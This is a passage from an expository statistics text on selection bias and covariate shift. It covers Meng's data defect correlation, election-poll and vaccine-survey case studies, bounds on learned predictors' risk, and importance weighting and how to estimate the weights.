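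Now measure the error in units of the standard error that a simple random sample of the same size would have. That standard error is σ√((1−f)/n) × √(N/(N−1)), and dividing the identity by it leaves

Z = ρ√(N−1).

If ρ keeps the same non-zero value, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the population size. Meng calls this the law of large populations. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, half of them on file, the measured risk of always-0 is about 42 standard errors from the truth. With a million patients it is 422. The error is −0.21 in both clinics, but the standard error that an unsuspecting analyst would report is ten times smaller in the larger one. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

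The effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would typically have the same error. A random sample of m people typically misses by σ/√m, so the effective sample size is about (σ/error)², or f / ((1−f)ρ²) in Meng's terms. This gives (0.50/0.21)², or about 6 patients, for always-0 and about 142 for predict-x. Adding records of the same kind would not raise either number. The same file is thus equivalent to a random sample more than twenty times larger when judging predict-x than when judging always-0, which is why Meng insists that data quality is always relative to a particular purpose.

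The population size only matters if ρ stays fixed while N grows. That is reasonable when each person decides whether to respond, because a population twice as large then yields twice as many responses. If a survey instead stops at 1,000 respondents with the same mix of people, the error stays the same and ρ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, which cancels the effect of N completely. According to Ricottone's notes, *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, the statistician Roderick Little objected along these lines in 2023: the correlation is no universal constant and has to vary with population size, other things equal. Little prefers to write the error as

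(1−f) × (average on file − average off file),

which is easier to think about. In the clinic, always-0 errs on 34% of the patients on file and 76% of those who are not, and 0.5 × (0.34 − 0.76) = −0.21.

A biased dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey if it covers enough of the population. One question that motivated Meng was whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. Comparing the middle factors, he found that the big dataset is better if its correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times. The correlation can't be estimated from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also notes, an analyst needs an outside source for the truth.

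### What the polls of 2016 were worth

Elections provide such a source once the votes are counted. Meng used the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, and focused on the 35,829 who had voted according to voter files. In each state he compared each candidate's unweighted share with the official result and solved the identity for ρ. The values for Clinton's voters centred on zero, while those for Trump's were almost all negative and centred near −0.005, which means that his voters were less likely to answer the survey.

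Meng then asked what this would imply for all the polls of the final weeks, which by his own very rough guess reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 and ρ = −0.005, the effective sample size is

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 400,

a reduction of more than 99.98%. The correlation looks negligible, but ρ cannot be large when so few people respond. In an evenly split population with 1% responding, it would reach only about 0.1 if one side never responded at all. A value of −0.005 corresponds to response rates of 0.95% for Trump voters and 1.05% for others, and a tied race would show him at 47.5%. An analyst treating the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points.

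The figure of 400 depends heavily on the assumption that the other polls had about the same correlation as the election study. That study reached about one actual voter in 3,800, and at that fraction the average correlation of −0.0045 gives an error of about 14 points. At a fraction of 1%, a similar correlation gives an error of 2.5 points. The pooled polls would have been worth about 13 random respondents if they had also been off by 14 points, and about 2,500 if careful weighting had reduced their error to one point. The calculation is convincing evidence that a slight reluctance to respond can destroy the value of millions of answers, but it is a much weaker estimate of how good the 2016 polls were.

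Meng also tested the law of large populations across states. If ρ is the same in every state, the logarithm of |Z| should rise with slope 0.5 against the logarithm of N. If there is no selection on the vote, the slope should be about zero. He found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). This is good evidence that Trump voters were under-represented, but weak evidence that a larger population itself makes estimates worse. The survey took a similar fraction of voters in each state, so larger states also had larger samples, and a bias of the same number of percentage points in every state would have produced nearly the same slope.

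Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the 60,000 respondents to the 2024 survey. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation for Trump was −0.0030. The state samples of all respondents, including non-voters, ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes were all between 12 and 22. Chooi also used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures in advance, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share across the states from 13 points to 5. Applying an earlier correlation was better justified here than in Meng's calculation because the survey and the fraction it sampled were much the same. Chooi warns that the correlation might shift in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it samples.

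### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published counts of the doses given during the 2021 vaccination campaign, so survey estimates could be checked as the campaign went on. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys from January to May. All three targeted US adults and asked whether they had had a first dose.

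| Survey | How it found people | Typical size | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | texts and emails to a random sample of households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | a standing panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues estimate that by April the Delphi–Facebook sample was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. For a proportion near one half, a random sample of (0.5/0.17)², or about 9 people, has a standard error of 0.17. The CDC's counts may also contain errors, but if they were off by 5%, the 17-point error would still be between 14 and 20 points.

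Delphi–Facebook's estimate was too high partly because it did not weight its answers by education or race, and its sample had too few people without a degree, who were less often vaccinated. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted by both and was still 14 points too high. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook did, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high at the time. The Ipsos panel also included people without home internet, whom the company gave tablets and a connection. However, two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC figure, so small size did not guarantee accuracy.

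Bradley and colleagues argue that the N in the law of large populations is the size of the group at the stage where representativeness breaks down, so it can differ between the three surveys even though they had the same target population. If Household Pulse went wrong by omitting the roughly one household in five without a known phone number or email address, N is 255 million. If the people it invited were representative and the bias came from who answered, N is about one million. For Axios–Ipsos, half of whose invited panellists respond, N could be as low as 2,000. With this definition the law can explain the differences between the surveys, but it is harder to use, because an analyst has to know where the sampling failed before choosing N.

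### Why the correlation is not a fixed property of a dataset

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Delphi–Facebook survey, responded to an earlier draft in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agree that their survey overestimated uptake, but object to using ρ as an index of data quality, mainly because it can rise even when the sampling stays the same.

Their demonstration uses a population of two equal groups. Members of group 1 are four times as likely to respond as members of group 2, and twice as likely to be vaccinated at any given date. Group 1 therefore makes up 80% of respondents, the same distortion as in the clinic's database. If a share v of group 1 is vaccinated, the covariance identity gives an error of 0.3 × (v − v/2) = 0.15v. The true rate is 0.75v and the survey estimate is 0.9v, which is always a fifth too high. The correlation between responding and being vaccinated,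 ρ, still changes as more people are vaccinated. For a daily sample of 30,000 from 250 million adults, it rises from 0.0009 when 15% of the population is vaccinated to 0.0038 when 75% is, although nobody's willingness to respond has changed.

Bradley and colleagues also concede in their methods section that a rising correlation need not mean that response behaviour has changed. They still attribute the growing error of the two big surveys mainly to growing ρ. This is arithmetically correct, but under the two-group model a growing ρ is only weak evidence that the surveys were getting worse.

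Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the effective sample size applies only to estimating the national average. They designed their survey to spot changes and compare places. It ranked the states by vaccine uptake on 27 March 2021 about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. In the first weeks of the campaign, when the states hardly differed, matching it would have taken a random sample of more than 70,000. A bias that affects all states similarly mostly cancels in a ranking, but not in a trend. The two-group survey would show uptake rising a fifth too fast, and Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys overestimated the slope.

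Measurement error can be mistaken for selection bias. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a perfect random sample in which half the people are vaccinated, but an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be. Solving the identity for ρ would give a large value, although selection did not cause the error. Meng had already limited the identity to cases where the recorded values can be trusted. The same caution applies to a predictor's loss. If the clinic's test misses ill patients, the recorded loss of always-0 will be lower than its true loss, even if the clinic records every patient with the same probability.

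*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), a machine-learning paper, uses Meng's identity to explain why more data can mislead a model's developers. The identity works well for that purpose, but ρ is an unreliable score for comparing datasets of different sizes, or one dataset at different times. It is usually better to report the error itself.

### A bound for every predictor

The exact identities require knowing which cases a predictor gets wrong. If we know only how uneven the sampling is, we can still limit the damage. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so a covariance can be no larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

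|R_η′(h) − R_η(h)| ≤ sd(g) × sd(L).

Both standard deviations are computed under the target distribution. In the clinic, g is 1.6 for half the patients and 0.4 for the other half, so sd(g) = 0.6. For always-0, the bound is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the actual change is 0.21. For predict-x, the bound is 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.21, seven times the actual change of 0.03, because the predictor's errors depend little on age.

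A loss between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with this recording rule a predictor's measured risk can be off by at most 0.30. A predictor reaches that limit only if it is always wrong about one age group and always right about the other. None of the four predictors reaches it, because each age group includes both ill and well patients.

Replacing ρ by 1 in Meng's identity gives a cruder bound, √((1−f)/f) × σ, which is 0.50 for always-0. The factor √((1−f)/f) is the standard deviation of R/f. R/f varies because patients of different ages have different chances of entry, and because chance decides which patients of the same age get in. In the clinic, R/f has variance 1, of which 0.36 comes from age and 0.64 from chance. Only the part from age can bias the risk systematically, and sd(g) measures only that part. Meng notes that the Koksma–Hlawka inequality, a classic bound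 on the error of numerical integration, also comes from replacing a correlation-like factor by 1.

The bound holds even if g has no upper limit, as long as its variance is finite. In Hein's example of two normal distributions, with means 0 and 1 and variance 1, g has no upper limit, but its variance is e − 1 ≈ 1.72 and its standard deviation is about 1.31. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound limits the error in the measured risk to 0.66. The largest error any such loss can produce is 0.38, the total variation distance between the two distributions.

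## When does biased sampling change which predictor is learned?

A learner who picks the predictor with the lowest training risk uses only the order of the risks, so biased sampling can distort the risks without changing the choice. The clinic's database understates the risk of always-0 by 0.21, but predict-x has both the lowest training risk (0.18) and the lowest target risk (0.15) of the four predictors, so the learner picks it with or without the bias.

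Suppose instead that the clinic needs a single policy for everyone, so that H contains only the two constant predictors. In the data on file, always-0 has a risk of 0.34 and always-1 a risk of 0.66. Among the clinic's actual patients, the risks are 0.55 and 0.45. The learner therefore picks always-0, which is wrong for ten more of every hundred actual patients than always-1.

A small bias is enough to cause this. If younger patients make up a share p of the file, always-0 has a training risk of 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p, which drops below one half once p exceeds 4/7. The choice therefore flips when the share of younger patients rises from 50% to just over 57%. Predict-x has a training risk of 0.2p + 0.1(1 − p), and no other predictor has a lower one at any value of p.

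### How much worse can the choice be?

Let ĥ be the predictor in H with the lowest training risk and h* the one with the lowest target risk. Let Δ be the largest gap |R_η′(h) − R_η(h)| over all h in H. The excess target risk of ĥ splits into three parts:

R_η(ĥ) − R_η(h*) = [R_η(ĥ) − R_η′(ĥ)] + [R_η′(ĥ) − R_η′(h*)] + [R_η′(h*) − R_η(h*)].

The first and third brackets are at most Δ each. The middle one is never positive, because ĥ has the lowest training risk. Hence

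R_η(ĥ) − R_η(h*) ≤ 2Δ.

If H is infinite and no predictor attains the lowest risk, the same steps work for predictors that come arbitrarily close to it.

For the two constants, the brackets are 0.21, −0.32 and 0.21, which add up to the loss of 0.10, while the bound is 0.42. With all four predictors, Δ is still 0.21 and the bound 0.42, but the actual loss is zero. The inequality limits how much harm the bias can do, but it is a poor guide to whether the bias does any. It ignores how much lower ĥ's risk on file is than the other predictors', and it counts changes that all predictors share. A bias that added 0.2 to every risk would give Δ = 0.2 without affecting the choice.

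The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. For example, suppose two predictors have target risks of 0.30 and 0.50, and the bias raises the first risk and lowers the second by slightly more than 0.10 each. The learner then picks the worse predictor, whose target risk is 0.20 higher, which is almost 2Δ.

A learner with a finite dataset can only estimate each predictor's training risk by its average loss. If every estimate is within ε of the training risk, the same argument bounds the excess by 2(Δ + ε). More data sampled the same way reduces ε but not Δ.

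### Classes that contain the best answer for every input

Under covariate shift, biased sampling is harmless in the long run if H contains a predictor h° that gives the best answer at every input x. The expected loss r(x, a) of giving the answer a at x is the same under the training law and the target law, because the distribution of the response given the input has not changed. The risk of h is the average of r(x, h(x)) over the inputs, so h° has the lowest risk under every distribution of inputs. In the clinic, h° is predict-x. Neither constant predictor is best at every x. The error rate of always-0 is 0.6 lower than that of always-1 among younger patients and 0.8 higher among older patients, so the mix of ages determines which is better overall.

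When H contains h°, a better inequality than 2Δ is available. The excess loss r(x, h(x)) − r(x, h°(x)) is never negative. If the importance weight w never exceeds some number B, then for every h

R_η(h) − R_η(h°) ≤ B × [R_η′(h) − R_η′(h°)].

For the clinic, B is 2.5. Always-0 has an excess of 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 on file and 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 among the actual patients, which is exactly 2.5 times larger because all of its excess comes from the older group. The bias makes the learner somewhat less efficient, but as the file grows and the training excess goes to zero, the target excess goes to zero too.

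*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) contains the best-known result of this kind. It concerns maximum likelihood, which chooses the model under which the observed responses are most probable. This is empirical risk minimisation with the loss −log f(y | x), where f is the probability the model gives to the response. If the model class contains the true distribution of the response given the input (that is, if it is well specified), ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically the best choice under covariate shift, and weighting the records brings no gain. If it does not, the unweighted estimate generally converges to the wrong member of the class, the one that fits best on the training inputs. Shimodaira showed that the asymptotically optimal weight is then the importance weight.

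*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that no model has lower expected log loss than the true one, whatever the distribution of inputs. At each input x, a model's expected log loss exceeds the true model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how one probability distribution differs from another that is zero when they agree and never negative. The average of this excess over any distribution of inputs is therefore also never negative.

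In the clinic example, a model with one disease rate per age group is well specified, and maximum likelihood converges to 0.2 and 0.9 on the biased file, as it would on a fair one. A model with a single rate for everybody is misspecified, and it converges to 0.34 on the biased file, although the best single rate for the clinic's patients is 0.55. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, studied linear models fitted with the weight raised to a power between 0 and 1. The limit of the fit generally depends on the power unless the model is correct. For the single-rate model, a power of ½ corrects part of the error, moving the limit from 0.34 to 0.43.

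### How rich is rich enough?

Whether H contains h° depends on the loss as well as on the functions in H. Under the 0-1 loss, predict-x is the best predictor whenever the disease rate is below one half among younger people and above one half among older people, so H can be good enough for classification even if none of its functions gives accurate probabilities.

Flexible models reduce this problem but do not remove it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends Shimodaira's conclusion to kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve by least squares with a penalty on roughness. If the true curve lies outside the space of functions that the kernel defines, for instance because it jumps and the space contains only smooth functions, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation under the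 training inputs. This generally differs from the best approximation under the target inputs. A larger space can approximate the true curve more closely, which brings the two approximations closer together. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that this explains why neural networks with very many parameters seem more robust to covariate shift.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, go further and argue that modern models are so expressive that the well-specified case is approximately the realistic one. But a small misspecification can still cause a large target error. Suppose some member of the class is within ε of the true mean response at every input, so its squared error is at most ε² under any input distribution. The predictor that least squares picks on file also has a training error of at most ε², but it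 may concentrate its errors on inputs that are rare on file. Its target error can then be as large as Bε². *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this misspecification amplification and shows that empirical risk minimisation does suffer from it in the worst case, even though the class contains a predictor that does not. A small ε would hardly matter with the clinic's B of 2.5, but with weights in the thousands, a model that looks nearly perfect on file could be poor in use.

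### Selection on the response

All of this assumes that the distribution of the response given the input stays the same. When selection depends on the response, the predictor with the lowest training risk can be the wrong choice for the target, and using a richer class only makes learning that predictor more likely. In the earlier example where the disease keeps older patients at home, only a third of the older patients in the training sample are ill. With all four predictors available, always-0 now has the lowest training risk, 0.22 compared with 0.27 for predict-x, but its target risk is 0.55, compared with 0.15 for predict-x.

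Under the 0-1 loss, the best answer changes when the odds of disease cross 1, so the odds rule shows when biased sampling changes the choice. The true odds among older patients are 9, so the answer for them changes only if r, the ratio of an ill patient's chance of entry to a well one's, falls below 1/9. In the example r is 1/18, so the answer changes. If the clinic had recorded ill older patients at one fifth of the rate of well ones, the odds in its records would have been 1.8 and the learner would still have chosen predict-x. If the learner has to estimate probabilities, any r other than 1 makes the estimate wrong.

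### What a finite file costs

Even a correct model learns slowly about inputs that are rare in the file. About 20 of every 100 records in the clinic's database are for older patients, compared with 50 in a fair sample. About 11% of ten-record files contain no older patients, and such a file gives no basis for choosing between always-0 and predict-x.

Theorists usually measure this effect by a minimax rate. They fix a set of possible problems, find the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over that set, and study how quickly that error falls as the number of records n grows. The rate depends heavily on what they assume about the truth.

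Ge and colleagues assume a correct model with d parameters. They also assume that the log loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and that the training data carry some information about every parameter. They do not need any limit on the importance weight. Write I_S and I_T for the Fisher information under the training and target inputs, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. For large n, the excess target risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

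Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The inverse of I_S gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in them matter on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method of any kind can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself.

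For the clinic's model with two disease rates, the trace is the sum of the two importance weights, 0.625 + 2.5 = 3.125. Without bias it would be 2. With many records, the error is proportional to the trace, so the clinic needs about 56% more records than it would with a fair sample to reach the same error.

Ge and colleagues consider linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The training inputs have mean zero and variance one in each of the d directions. The target inputs have variance σ² in each direction, and their mean lies at a distance a from zero. The trace is then a² + σ²d. With one input, a = 1 and σ = 1, it is 2 instead of 1, so the learner needs only twice as many records, even though the importance weight exp(x − ½) has no upper limit. But the guarantee holds only above a certain sample size. For logistic regression, this is of order d⁴(1 + a⁶), which comes to 160,000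 with 20 inputs and no shift. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be higher than necessary.

Kernel regression assumes less about the shape of the truth. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true curve lies in the kernel's function space and that the importance weight is at most B. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the literature makes this second assumption, or else lets the weight be unbounded but assumes that the analyst knows it exactly. Under Ma and colleagues' conditions, unweighted kernel ridge regression has a squared target error of about

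σ²BD/n

for a space of D dimensions, where σ² now stands for the noise variance, and about (σ²B/n)^(2α/(2α+1)) for an infinite-dimensional space. Here α describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decline, and a larger α means a smoother and smaller space. Logarithmic factors aside, no method does better in the worst case. In both formulas n appears only as n/B, so in the worst case a biased file is worth a fair one B times smaller. For the clinic that would mean 2.5 times as many records, compared with the 1.56 times that Ge's formula gives for its actual bias.

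To reach these rates, the learner has to reduce the roughness penalty as B grows. When α is 1 and B is 8, the penalty has to be half its usual value. A learner who tunes the penalty on held-out records from the same biased sample will choose one suited to the training distribution, which tends to smooth too much for the target distribution.

Instead of penalising roughness, a learner can minimise the squared error among all curves below a fixed roughness. This works as well as the penalty without covariate shift, but can do worse with it. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which the true curve satisfies the limit, yet the target error of the constrained method is at least of order B³/n², for an α of 1. If B grows like n^(2/3), this bound does not shrink, while the error of the penalised method falls like n^(−2/9). The training inputs determine which curve within the limit fits best,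 and that curve can be far from the truth under the target inputs. The penalised method avoids this by using curves considerably rougher than the true one. The failure requires extreme weights, because B³/n² exceeds the best possible rate only when B is above roughly n^(4/7), which is about 2,700 for a million records.

### When training cases thin out

A single limit B does not distinguish between different kinds of gaps in the training data. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, look at how the training data thin out near each target input. The training and target laws have transfer exponent γ if every ball of radius r around a target input has training probability at least a constant times r^γ times its target probability. If the importance weight is bounded, γ is 0. If the target inputs are uniform on an interval and the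 training density falls to zero like |x|^γ at one point, the exponent is γ and the weight is unbounded. The exponent can be finite even when no importance weight exists. For example, it is 1 if the training inputs fill a cube and the target inputs lie on a plane through it. If the training and target laws are swapped, the exponent is infinite, because the target then contains cases that never occur in training.

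Their problem is classification with two classes. They assume that the probability of y = 1 changes smoothly with x, with an exponent α between 0 and 1 (1 if its slope is bounded), and that it falls within t of one half for at most a share t^β of target cases, up to a constant. If the target inputs also cover a region of dimension d fairly evenly, the best possible excess target risk from n biased records is of order

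n^(−(β+1)/(d₀ + γ/α)), where d₀ = 2 + d/α.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority class among the most similar records, reaches this rate without any weighting. The simplest case has one input, α = 1 and no restriction on how often the probability is near one half (β = 0):

| γ | Excess risk falls like | Records needed to halve it | Fair records that 10,000 biased ones replace |
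|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many | 10,000 |
| 1 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 1,000 |
| 3 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many | 100 |

The last column ignores constants, which can be large. For example, γ is 0 whether the largest weight is 2.5 or 2,500. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that the rate cannot improve even if the learner knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled target cases reveal only the inputs, so they do not improve the rate, and neither does knowing the importance weights.

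They point out that γ is infinite for two normal distributions that are far enough apart, and suggest that such problems may be hard for any method. Under Ge's assumptions, the same kind of shift adds only a² to the trace for linear regression. The two results are consistent because a straight line fitted in one region also holds in the next, whereas a curve that is merely smooth has to be learned region by region. How much a biased sample increases the error depends as much on what the learner can safely assume about the truth as on the two distributions.

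### Theory from 2026

Transfer exponents are of little use when the inputs have no upper limit, as with incomes or waiting times, because they are usually infinite there. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces them with the average of p(X)^(−γ) over the target inputs, where p is the training density. This average is large when many target cases lie where training cases are rare. Let γ* be the largest γ up to which it remains finite. For a regression curve with smoothness β between 0 and 1 and d inputs, the squared target error falls like

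n^(−min(γ*, ρ)), where ρ = 2β/(2β + d),

apart from logarithms. Without covariate shift, and with inputs spread evenly over a bounded region, the rate is n^(−ρ). A biased sample therefore leaves the exponent unchanged until γ* drops below ρ. If both input densities are exponential, proportional to e^(−ax) in the target and e^(−bx) in training, γ* is a/b. With one input and β = 1, ρ is 2/3, so a training density that declines up to one and a half times as fast as the target does no harm to the exponent. At twice as fast, the error falls like n^(−1/2).

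The theory also covers a learner who has m fair records as well as n biased ones. Earlier results mostly gave the better of the two separate rates, but Zamolodtchikov finds conditions under which combining the samples gives a faster rate than either alone. In the exponential example where the training density falls twice as fast as the test density, the combined error is of order (nm)^(−1/3) as long as m lies between √n and n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million biased records alone give an error of about 0.001 and 10,000 fair ones about 0.002, while together they give about 0.0005. The gain comes from the region where the two samples are about equally dense.

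These rates hold only for distributions whose density is roughly constant across small neighbourhoods. This rules out normal distributions and training densities that fall to zero like a power of x, one of Kpotufe and Martinet's main examples. Zamolodtchikov compares his results with separate work on that power-law case and finds that only some of the rates agree, so the class of distributions affects the rates in ways that γ* alone does not capture. Using his estimator also requires knowing ρ, and therefore the smoothness of the true curve.

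For neural networks, *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the error of least squares with weighted records from several sources. The expected squared target error is at most three times the smallest error any network in the class achieves on the target, plus a term that grows with the size of the network and shrinks with an effective sample size, plus a negligible remainder. The first term has no factor B, so weighting avoids the amplification that can occur with unweighted least squares. The mismatch between the sources and the target affects the bound through the effective sample size instead.

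## Can reweighting the sample undo the bias?

If a learner knows the importance weight w = dη/dη′ of every record, there is a direct remedy for biased sampling. Multiply each record's loss by its weight and choose the predictor with the lowest weighted average,

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Since w dη′ = dη, the expected value of this average is the target risk. In the clinic example, weights of 0.625 and 2.5 change the risk of always-0 from 0.34 to its target value of 0.55, and that of always-1 from 0.66 to 0.45, so a learner who needs one policy for everyone now picks always-1, the better of the two. The correction is exact for every predictor and every loss, but only on average over all possible sampled files. In a single file, a few records with large weights can determine the result.

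### The price in sample size

The usual measure of this extra noise is the mean squared weight, which for the clinic is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625. If the weights are unrelated to the losses, a weighted average over n records is about as variable as a plain average over n/1.5625 = 0.64n fairly sampled records, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 640. Meng's effective sample size of about 6 for always-0 included the effect of bias. Weighting removes the bias, so the effective sample size now grows in proportion to the number of records.

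The factor 0.64 is a rule of thumb, and the actual factor depends on the predictor. The losses of always-0 fall mostly on older patients, who have the large weights, so 1,000 weighted records estimate its loss only about as precisely as 280 fair ones. Dividing the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n raises the 280 to about 700, because it cancels much of the error from a file that happens to hold too many or too few older patients. For predict-x the figure is about 770 either way.

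The loss in effective sample size can be far larger. When the training and target inputs are normal with variance 1 and means a distance a apart, the mean squared weight is exp(a²). At a = 1 it is 2.7, and the effective sample size is a little over a third of the number of records. At a = 3 it is about 8,100, and a million records have an effective sample size of about 120. Small shifts in many inputs also add up. If twenty independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, a² is 5 and the mean squared weight is 148.

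Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, a paper from 2010, turned this cost into a guarantee. Assume that the weights are known and at most M, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that H is finite. Write d₂ for the mean squared weight and R̂_w(h) for the weighted average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_η(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M ln(|H|/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d₂ ln(|H|/δ)/n).

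The term with M shrinks like 1/n, so in a large file d₂ matters more than the largest weight. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the target and 0.05% of the file. Its weight is 100, but d₂ is only about 5.9. With four predictors, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error bound of 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only M, gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

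The error of reweighting does depend on d₂. If H contains a predictor that is wrong about every case, its weighted loss is the average weight in the sample, which has variance (d₂ − 1)/n. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show that, for such a class, the largest error in estimating a predictor's loss this way is at least √((d₂ − 1)/4n) with some fixed probability, however large n is. For unbounded weights they prove a slower rate, n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), provided that d₂ is finite.

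When d₂ is infinite, weighting can fail even if the weights are exactly right. For normal distributions, d₂ is infinite when the standard deviation of the training inputs is at most 0.71 times that of the target. Cortes and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to points drawn from mixtures of normal distributions in the plane. The weighted learner succeeded quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. The few training points far from the centre had such large weights that they alone determined the classifier.

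### Weaker weights

Many analysts accept some bias to reduce noise. Flattened weights are w raised to a power between 0 and 1, and truncated weights are w capped at some limit. Kimura and Hino describe relative weights, which divide the target density by a mixture of the target and training densities, so no weight can exceed 1 divided by the target's share of the mixture. The table shows each method applied to the clinic, with the weights scaled to average 1 on file.

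| Weights | Risk of always-0 | 1,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.34 | 1,000 |
| relative, equal mixture | 0.42 | 920 |
| flattened, power ½ | 0.43 | 900 |
| truncated at 1.5 | 0.46 | 840 |
| full | 0.55 | 640 |

All three compromises leave the risk of always-0 below one half, so a learner choosing between the two constants would still pick the wrong one. With flattened weights, it picks the right one only when the power exceeds 0.79. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri also warn that capping the weights does not always improve performance.

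A learner can choose the power by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the file and measures the loss there, but the held-out losses need weights too. Kimura and Hino show that the fully weighted version gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target risk, but they also cite experiments in which weighted estimates were consistently too low.

Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model with the weights raised to each of several powers from 0 to 1, then mix the fits instead of choosing one. They set the proportions to minimise an estimate of the target error, which is the mixture's distance from the fully weighted fit plus a penalty for noise. If no linear model is correct, the excess target error of the mixture approaches that of the best possible mixture as the samples grow. If the linear model is correct, the mixture concentrates near the unweighted fit, which is then the best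 choice, but only if the penalty grows with the sample. Both theorems assume bounded weights, a fixed number of coefficients and fairly accurate estimates of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth certificates, predicting birth weights in 2024 from files of 50 to 200 births in 2016. At all four file sizes, the mixture did best and full weighting did worse than no weighting. The differences were small. With 200 births, the mixture's squared error averaged 0.0005 kg² above that of the best method in each trial, compared with 0.0009 for no weighting and 0.0010 for full weighting.

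### Estimating the weights

The analyst rarely knows the weights. Under covariate shift w depends only on x, so unlabelled target data, meaning target inputs without their responses, are enough to estimate it. The clinic's patient list provides such data if it gives everyone's age. If the list has 500 younger and 500 older patients, and 400 of the younger and 100 of the older are on file, the estimated selection probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated weights are proportional to their inverses.

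Estimated weights can work better than true ones. Suppose a file of 100 contains 25 older patients instead of the expected 20. The true weight for older patients is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, but the weight that makes this file match the population is 0.5/0.25 = 2. Computing the weights from the file's actual shares cuts the variance of the estimated risk of always-0 from about 0.35/n to 0.16/n.

Counting fails when inputs have many possible values and hardly any two cases are alike. Kernel mean matching instead weights the cases on file so that the averages of certain features equal their averages in the target sample. With age as the only feature, the weights a and b for younger and older patients must satisfy 0.8a + 0.2b = 1 and 0.2b = 0.5, so a = 0.625 and b = 2.5. Matching a few averages does not generally determine the weights, but a rich enough kernel supplies so many features that their averages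 identify the distribution.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If we pool 1,000 records from the file with 1,000 entries from the patient list, the pool has 200 older patients from the file and 500 from the list. The odds that an older patient comes from the list are therefore 500 to 200, or 2.5, which is the weight for older patients. For younger patients the odds are 500 to 800, or 0.625.

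Direct ratio fitting chooses a function v(x) as close as possible to w. The squared distance between them under the training law is

∫ (v − w)² dη′ = ∫ v² dη′ − 2 ∫ v dη + constant,

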